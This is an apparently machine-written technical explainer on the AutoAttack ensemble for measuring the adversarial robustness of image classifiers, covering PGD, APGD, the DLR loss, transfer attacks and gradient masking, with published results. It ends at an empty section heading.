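# AutoAttack: an ensemble of adversarial attacks for measuring robustness, directly and by transfer

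## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and transfer

AutoAttack is a set of four automated attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. Each attack searches for a small change to the picture that makes the classifier answer wrongly. The share of pictures on which all four attacks fail is a measure of the classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the set in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a test that researchers could run on a new classifier without tuning anything by hand.

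The weakness that AutoAttack tests for has been known since at least 2004, when researchers showed that they could fool the simple linear classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, and one of them named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses and attacks, but measuring whether a defense works is still hard, partly because of how adversarial examples are defined.

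### The definition and its limits

A classifier with K classes computes K scores for an input, called logits, and answers with the class whose score is highest. Take an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. In Croce and Hein's definition, another image z is an adversarial example for x if

argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c,  d(x, z) ≤ ε,  and every value in z lies between 0 and 1,

where gₖ is the score for class k and d is some measure of the distance between two images. In words, the classifier gets z wrong, z lies within distance ε (epsilon) of the original, and z is still a valid image.

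Most research on adversarial examples uses one of two distances. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |zᵢ − xᵢ|. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(zᵢ − xᵢ)². Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual l-infinity limit for these images is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The usual l2 limit is 0.5, which allows an attacker to change one value by half its range or every value by a little over two levels.

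The limit ε has to be small because the definition assumes that every input within distance ε of the original has the same true class. If the limit is too large, that assumption fails and the measurement is meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier could classify correctly.

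The choice of distance and ε is part of the threat model, the rules that an attack must obey. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A claim of robustness that leaves any of this out cannot be tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim, which is 90% accuracy under l-infinity changes of at most 0.031 (8/255, rounded) when the attacker has full access to the network.

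Real attackers are not bound by distance limits. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring the images, rather than optimization. Carlini and colleagues concede that distance limits match real threats poorly. They defend the practice on the grounds that a classifier that fails even under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, so the test can expose weaknesses even where it cannot certify that a classifier is robust.

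### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the limit. The second condition covers every point in a region of 3,072 dimensions, which is too many to check one by one. Random sampling is little help. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure.

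So researchers attack the classifier and count the survivors. When an attack succeeds on an image, it has proved that an adversarial example exists. When it fails, it has proved nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. The measured figure can therefore equal the true robust accuracy or exceed it, but never fall below it:

true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any particular attack.

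Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. They tested a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. At the 8/255 limit, its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A researcher who had used only the single-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that a suboptimal attack may give this kind of false sense of security.

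For a few networks, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs usually work only for networks designed with the proof in mind, and that other networks are often too large to verify even at modest sizes.

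The bound also implies that attacks should be combined image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of four, and another breaks images 2 and 3. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But an attacker needs only one success per image, and three of the four images have an adversarial example, so the correct figure is 25%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method over reporting the best single attack.

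### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use gradients to search for adversarial examples. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The attacker then computes the gradient of L with respect to the image, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack above, computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

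That would be the best possible move if the loss were a straight slope. It curves, so a careful attacker takes smaller steps and looks again after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues write as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where y is the correct class, α is the step size and Π is the projection, the operation that returns a point to the allowed region. Under the l-infinity limit the projection is simple clipping: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge. (Under the l2 limit the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and shrinks the total change to length ε if it has grown too long.) Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the region and took steps of two levels each, with a limit of eight.

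The loss has many separate peaks within the region, and PGD could in principle get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This is good evidence for the networks they examined, which were trained either normally or against PGD, but weak evidence about defenses that interfere with the gradients. Croce and Hein later traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

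### Adversarial training

The same search can serve the defender. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, the trainer approximates the inner maximum by running PGD against the current network, then works toward the outer minimum by updating the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, shows that such an update reduces the worst-case loss when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily during training.

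Adversarial training fails when the inner attack is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large ε, the networks learned to handle FGSM's narrow set of changes and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The architecture that reached 87.3% with it can reach 95.2% without it. Still, Croce and Hein count adversarial training among the few defenses that nobody had defeated by 2020, and the most robust networks they tested were trained with variations of it.

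### Gradient masking

Many other defenses seemed to work because they masked their gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as having local gradients that do not usefully point toward the nearest adversarial examples, which still exist. A network can mask its gradients by being extremely confident. If it gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Randomness can have a similar effect. The same paper plots the loss of a defense that applies random processing to each image before classifying it, and the surface is full of spikes. Holding the random choices fixed makes the surface much smoother, though it still has a significant local minimum that can trap a gradient search.

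Carlini and colleagues list signs that distinguish a masked network from a robust one, since the two look alike under PGD. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one. Accuracy should fall to chance level once ε is large enough. An attack that uses no gradients should almost never succeed on an image where a gradient attack has failed. If it often does, the gradients are probably unreliable.

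### What the attacker can see

PGD needs the network's parameters, since without them there is no gradient to compute. An attack with this access is a white-box attack; Vassilev and colleagues define it as one made with full knowledge of the system, defenses included. In a black-box attack the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and "gray-box" covers the range between. (In November 2026 NIST (2026) put a new draft of the taxonomy out for comment, with its focus on attacks on AI agents. The definitions here are those of the final 2025 edition.)

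A black-box attacker who can send images to the classifier and read its outputs can make a query-based attack. If the outputs include a score for each class, the attacker can try a change and keep it if the score of the correct class drops. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks score-based, and they call attacks that use only the final label decision-based. Having only the label makes the search slower. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

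Carlini and colleagues justify testing with white-box attacks, even though real attackers seldom have the parameters, by citing Kerckhoffs' principle. This old rule of cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true.

### Transfer

A transfer attack requires neither the target network's parameters nor its outputs. The attacker obtains or trains a different network, called the surrogate, uses a white-box attack to make adversarial examples for it, and submits them to the target. These examples often fool the target too, even when the two networks have different architectures and were trained on different images.

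Adversarial examples can transfer partly because the gradients of the surrogate and target need to agree only roughly. A small change δ alters the target's loss by approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of δᵢ times the target's gradient at i. An FGSM attack on the surrogate sets each δᵢ to +ε or −ε according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. This raises the target's loss wherever the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it elsewhere. Over 3,072 values, rough agreement in sign is enough to make the total well above zero. Consistent with this, Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks and stronger adversarial training weakened the correlation between the two models' gradients, and that transferred examples became less effective.

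The reason separately trained networks agree is less settled. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which different models learned intersecting decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted class changes). They also cite work linking transfer success to the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. These are the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, according to where they made the examples:

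| Attack | On the target itself | On an independently trained copy | On a copy trained only on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD on the CW loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not given |

The CW loss, from an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong ones. The network's accuracy without any attack is 87.3%, so examples from the ordinarily trained copy barely lowered it, and a reader who saw only that column would think the network nearly immune. The CW attack, in the bottom row, was the strongest of the three when its examples were made directly on the target, but the weakest by more than eleven points when they were made on the independent copy. An attack's strength on the network where it runs is therefore a poor guide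 to how well its examples transfer. Carlini and colleagues advise making examples that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence, since a point that has barely crossed one network's boundary may not cross another's.

Like any attack, a transfer attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound is usually looser than the one from a white-box attack, but it is tighter when the target masks its gradients, because the attacker computes every gradient on the surrogate, where the target's masking has no effect. A transfer attack that beats the white-box attack is therefore another sign of gradient masking.

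### AutoAttack and its two uses

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss called DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses the network's scores but not its gradients. All settings are fixed in advance for every dataset and network, with 100 steps for each run of the three white-box attacks and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without a random component, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Carlini and colleagues, however, hold that running existing attacks with default settings is never sufficient, and that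 a defense must be tested against adaptive attacks designed specifically for it. Croce and Hein reply that even papers that tried to follow this advice got their evaluations wrong. They offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and don't claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

Researchers use AutoAttack directly or by transfer. In direct use, they run it on the target, and the robust accuracy is the share of images that the target still classifies correctly. In transfer use, they run it on a surrogate, save the resulting images, and count how many the target classifies correctly. According to Croce and colleagues, the designers of SODEF, a defense built on top of an existing robust network, did both. In transfer use, AutoAttack searches using only the surrogate's gradients and scores, and an attack counts as successful when the surrogate misclassifies the image.

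## Auto-PGD and the DLR loss, shown on classifiers whose gradients vanish

Two CIFAR-10 models show why AutoAttack needed the DLR loss as well as cross-entropy. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) trained a network so that its decision boundary stays at least ε away from the training images. It classifies 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it with Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD. It classified 79.67% correctly under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% under APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss.

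The other model, a more extreme case, comes from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a different training loss as a defense. The model's accuracy is 93.52% without an attack, 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with targeted DLR. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and includes a version that Pang and colleagues combined with adversarial training.

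| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | All of AutoAttack | Figure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Pang, with adversarial training | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 43.48 | 55.0 |

The last column shows that Atzmon and colleagues' own figure is within three points of AutoAttack's, so the weak attack had not misled them. Pang and colleagues overstated the robustness of both their networks. Any robustness their method has seems to come from the adversarial training.

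### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Write z₁, …, z_K for the logits and y for the correct class. The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ.

A step along this gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so both parts of the gradient shrink as p_y approaches 1.

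In exact arithmetic, tiny gradients would not hurt an l-infinity PGD attack, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Even 10⁻⁸⁰ has a sign. But a computer replaces numbers too small for it to store with zero, which is called underflow. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not change the image.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, worked out when this happens. Let Δ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. The second class's probability is at most exp(−Δ), which underflows once Δ passes about 17 in half precision, 103 in single precision (the usual format) and 744 in double precision. They found that most gaps in the Atzmon network were above the single-precision threshold, many of them in the thousands. No gap exceeded 10 in a network trained with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial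 training.

The Pang network is designed to have large gaps between its logits. Its last layer outputs features φ(x), and each class has a fixed center μᵢ in feature space. Training minimizes ½‖φ(x) − μ_y‖², half the squared distance to the correct center, and the network predicts the class whose center is nearest. Pang and colleagues wanted the features of each class to form a dense cluster, on the theory that a network learns robustly where many training examples are close together. They gave every center a length of 10 and spread the centers as widely as possible. For ten classes, this puts any two centers at a squared distance of about 222. If the logits are negative squared distances, an image whose features lie at the center of its class has one logit of 0 and nine of about −222.

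*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests this defense among others and reports a similar pattern, with the largest logit usually near 0 and the rest near −200. This gap is well past the single-precision threshold. Double precision would in principle be enough for gaps of 200, but not for the gaps of thousands in the Atzmon network.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

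Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change a classifier's answers, because the highest logit stays the highest. But it changes the probabilities, which can make a classifier look robust without making it harder to fool. Croce and Hein tested the reverse by dividing the Atzmon network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time, with ε = 0.031 and 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. This result fits Yu and Xu's threshold, because a logit gap of 5,000 still causes underflow after division by 10, but not after division by 100.

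The trick was four years old. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that a defense called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defense did this by enlarging the inputs to the softmax function. In a short companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank those inputs again, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the classifier to give their chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

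Rescaling did much less against the Pang defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. (The 24% is far below the 89.48% that Croce and Hein measured with cross-entropy, so the two evaluations must have differed in the network or the attack.) A likely reason for the small drop is that the division makes the nine wrong classes almost equally probable. The gradient then pulls the features toward all nine wrong centers at once. Since the ten centers add up to zero, the combined pull points directly away from the correct center and toward no other class in particular.

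The attack that worked aimed at one center at a time, minimizing ‖φ(x) − μᵢ‖² for each wrong class i in turn, and it reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. Pang and colleagues had used almost the same loss in their own targeted attack, but with a single target label per image, and that attack left a smaller network with 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. An untargeted version, which pushed the features away from the correct center, left it with 24.8%.

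Pang and colleagues had also checked for gradient masking. They ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and found that with more samples its results approached those of PGD but did not surpass them. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real. But they had adapted all their attacks to the same training loss. If increasing that loss is a poor way to change the predicted class, gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can both miss adversarial examples, and their similar results are not good evidence of robustness.

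### The CW, DLR and targeted DLR losses

Both models suggest avoiding the softmax function and attacking the logits directly. The CW loss does this:

CW = −z_y + max_{i≠y} zᵢ.

The CW loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong, so an attack succeeds if it makes the loss positive. Cross-entropy has no such fixed threshold when there are more than two classes. The CW loss also contains no exponentials that could underflow. However, it still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

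Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let z_π1 ≥ z_π2 ≥ z_π3 ≥ … be the logits in decreasing order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

The numerator is the CW loss, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Shifting the logits or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change the loss. If every zᵢ becomes a·zᵢ + b, where a is positive, the logits keep their order and each difference zᵢ − zⱼ becomes a(zᵢ − zⱼ), because b cancels. The numerator and denominator are both multiplied by a, so a cancels too. Since the loss is unchanged at every image, its gradient is also unchanged.

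Take a classifier with three classes and logits (10, 8, 2), where the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88, and the cross-entropy gradient is about

−0.1195 ∇z₁ + 0.1192 ∇z₂ + 0.0003 ∇z₃,

which gives an attacker plenty to work with. Now multiply the logits by 100, to get (1000, 800, 200). DLR is −200/800, still −0.25. The runner-up's probability is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is zero in single precision. The correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and every coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient is zero.

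While the classifier is right, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Its denominator cancels the scale and also makes the loss depend on the third-largest logit. In the example, raising the runner-up from 8 to 9 improves the loss from −0.25 to −0.125, while raising the third logit from 2 to 3 worsens it to about −0.29. The loss therefore steers the search toward points where the runner-up catches up with the correct class and the third class stays behind.

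For a targeted attack aimed at a wrong class t, the loss is

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

The same proof applies, since the denominator is the average of two differences, z_π1 − z_π3 and z_π1 − z_π4. The fourth logit keeps the loss from becoming constant. If the denominator were still z_π1 − z_π3 and the target were the class in third place, the fraction would be −1 as long as the correct class was in first place, and its gradient would be zero.

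The DLR loss also needs at least three classes, and targeted DLR needs at least four. With two classes, substituting the second-largest logit for the missing third would not help, because the loss would then be −1 for every correctly classified image. Anyone testing a two-class model has to replace the DLR loss or leave out the attack that uses it, which makes the test weaker.

AutoAttack runs targeted DLR against nine classes, those with the highest logits on the original image apart from the correct class. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class. Untargeted DLR with five restarts reduced the Atzmon network's accuracy to 44.50%, while targeted DLR reduced it to 41.16%. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons outside MNIST, by up to 12.48 points, but it was usually weaker on MNIST. AutoAttack keeps cross-entropy for its other APGD attack, partly because that loss gave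 the best results against classifiers with a random component. Against those classifiers, it helps to push the correct class's probability well below the point where the prediction changes.

### How APGD sets its step size

Even with a better loss, an attacker still has to choose a step size. Croce and Hein found three weaknesses in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, it ignores how many steps are available, and it does not respond to whether the loss is still rising. In their tests, PGD's loss usually leveled off after a few steps, so adding more steps made little difference.

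APGD starts with large steps that explore the allowed region, then moves to small ones that refine the best point so far. The first step size, η, is 2ε. For an l-infinity attack this is the full width of the region, enough to carry any pixel value from one edge to the other. After the first step, each iteration computes

uₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ),

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).

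The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is called momentum. If a pixel value has just risen by two levels and the new PGD step would lower it by four, APGD lowers it by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 levels. Momentum dampens the zigzagging that large steps can cause. APGD also stores the point with the highest loss so far.

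At certain checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. A search might repeatedly climb for three steps and fall back on the fourth, so that exactly 75% of its steps raise the loss without making overall progress. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best point it has stored, because small steps are most useful near a good solution.

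The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of steps. The first two fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total steps, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. To keep its step size at the first checkpoint, APGD must have raised the loss on at least 17 of the first 22 steps. At ε = 8/255, it begins with a step size of 16/255 and needs three halvings to reach the 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used, which can happen no earlier than step 57. The attacker chooses only the number of steps, and the checkpoints scale with it, so with 1,000 steps the first would come at step 220.

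Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with the same momentum as APGD, trying seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. They ran APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, as expected from a longer period of exploration.

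### APGD against six versions of PGD

A broader comparison covered all 43 non-random models in the study trained for l-infinity robustness. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The PGD averages below are for the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which did best most often.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD matched or beat all six versions |
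|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

This is a demanding test for APGD, because the best of the six versions varied by model and a user would not know in advance which to run. Still, the step size gained only one or two points on average, while changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR gained more than four. But the step size matters a great deal for some combinations of model and loss. On the Atzmon network with the DLR loss, for example, PGD without momentum gave 57.45% at a step size of ε/10 and 44.62% at 2ε.

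With cross-entropy, at least one version of PGD did better than APGD on 11 models. The difference was less than a tenth of a point on five of them and between 2 and 7 points on the other six, where PGD with steps of 2ε did best each time. Steps that large push every pixel value to an edge of its range, so the search jumps between corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein call this an informed random search, and suspect that these defenses distort the loss so badly that such jumps work better than gradual ascent. On most other models, 2ε was the worst of the three step sizes. APGD also begins with steps of 2ε, but it halves them when the loss stops rising, which is a disadvantage when the loss is misleading. The full AutoAttack ensemble still gave much lower robust accuracy for these models than any version of PGD.

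DLR and CW are closer in performance than the opening examples might suggest, since the CW loss would also have exposed both models. On the Pang network, PGD with CW left between 0.47% and 1.88% accuracy, depending on the version. On the Atzmon network, APGD with CW left about 40%, less than the roughly 44% left with untargeted DLR. The softmax function caused the failure on these networks, and both losses avoid it.

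The evidence for DLR comes from other models. Comparing the best result for each loss, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The largest gap was on a network with 56.71% accuracy under the best CW attack and 35.15% under the best DLR attack. For networks trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

### Later work on these losses

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and Bailey, 2020) describes another way that losses like CW can fail, even without underflow. These losses have one term for the correct class and one for the strongest wrong class. If one term's gradient is much larger, it dominates the attack's search and can push the search in a poor direction. The paper's attack works on the terms separately before combining them. Of the 17 defenses examined, 6 were susceptible, and the attack lowered their robust accuracy by about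 2% more than the best existing single attack did. DLR has the same two terms in its numerator, so it could have the same problem.

Yu and Xu argue that floating-point arithmetic causes trouble even when nothing underflows, because rounding errors distort small gradients. Their remedy, MIFPE, keeps the cross-entropy loss but divides the logits by the current gap Δ at every step, so the gap entering the softmax is always 1. Δ is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. On the Atzmon network, robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR, 40.07% with CW and 40.06% with MIFPE. On the TRADES network, where underflow was not an issue, the figures were 55.21%, 54.11%, 53.94% and 53.22%, in the same order. The best known attack on that network, an ensemble using at least 4,900 steps, gave 53.08%.

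MIFPE works well, but the explanation that it works by reducing rounding errors is less convincing. Yu and Xu repeated their TRADES experiment in half, single and double precision and found nearly the same robust accuracy under ordinary PGD. They concluded that higher precision is not a solution. But rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller in double precision than in single, so the attack should have improved if rounding were the main problem.

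Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient, which may matter more. Suppose the logits are 5, 4.9 and 4, with the first class correct. Under cross-entropy without rescaling, the third class has about 41% as much weight in the gradient as the runner-up. MIFPE multiplies these logits by 10, and that figure falls to about 0.01%, so the attack can concentrate on the runner-up. When the gap between the top two logits is large, MIFPE shrinks the logits instead and spreads the weight over more classes.

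In a follow-up, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues derived the scale that minimizes their bound on the relative error, and recomputed it at every step. With two classes, their condition for an attack that has not yet succeeded gives a scaled gap of about 1.28, not far from the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had found by experiment. The new version was slightly worse than MIFPE on two of the models they tested, and improved on it by less than 0.2 points on the others.

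A larger gap remained on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the MMA method, where robust accuracy was 47.05% under the new loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack. Much of that difference is probably due to AutoAttack's use of targeted attacks. On another MMA network, Croce and Hein had measured 50.26% with untargeted DLR and 41.74% with targeted DLR.

Targets are expensive, however, because the attack has to run once for each. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, looked for a cheaper way to get the same strength. They used cross-entropy for APGD's initial gradient and untargeted DLR for the main search. In a refined version, the first few DLR steps also push the image away from the class in tenth place. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images:

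| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| Refined version | 67.44% | 275 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The refined version came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy gave only 69.55%. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found the same order of results on the larger networks and other datasets they tried, and suggest replacing untargeted DLR in AutoAttack with one of their versions.

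## FAB and Square Attack, shown on a classifier that resists gradient attacks

The DLR loss helps when a classifier's gradients vanish because its logits are too large. It does not help when the gradients are accurate only over a tiny distance. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed a network whose output jumps as the input changes, so its gradient at one point is of little use at the next. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 for a version with adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, mostly because of Square Attack. These are Croce and Hein's results:

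| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four | 18.50% |

FAB did not break any of the 7,928 test images that the network classifies correctly. Square Attack broke about three quarters of them. The APGD attacks account for the remaining drop from 20.44% to 18.50%, because they broke 194 images that Square Attack missed. (Xiao and colleagues reported 81.6% accuracy without an attack, so the network that Croce and Hein tested may not be exactly the one behind the 52.4%.)

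### An activation function that jumps

A neural network passes the values between its layers through an activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Xiao and colleagues instead used k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. In the network above, k is a tenth of the layer's size.

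Suppose a k-WTA layer with k = 2 receives the values 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. It keeps the first two and sets the third to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the layer keeps that value and sets the second to zero instead. Suppose the next layer multiplies the second value by 4 and the third by −4, then adds the results. With k-WTA, the change to the image moves this sum from 12.04 to −12.08. ReLU would keep all three values, so the sum would only move from 0.04 to −0.04.

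If unit j replaces unit i among the k active units when both have the value v, the input to the next layer jumps by v(Wⱼ − Wᵢ), where Wᵢ is the vector of the next layer's weights for unit i. ReLU causes no such jumps because a unit switches on or off only at v = 0. A smaller k makes the jumps larger because the units that swap then have larger values.

Between jumps the network is linear and its gradient is correct, but the linear pieces are very small. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* plots the loss of a k-WTA network along a random direction, over changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range. Even at this scale, the loss is roughly constant only over short stretches and jumps repeatedly between different values. A PGD step of two levels out of 255 is about eight times as long as the whole plotted range.

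The network can still be trained despite the jumps, because training uses gradients with respect to the weights rather than the image. Xiao and colleagues argue that a small change to the weights switches units on or off for only a few training images, so the average loss over all of them remains fairly smooth.

### Why the original tests missed the weakness

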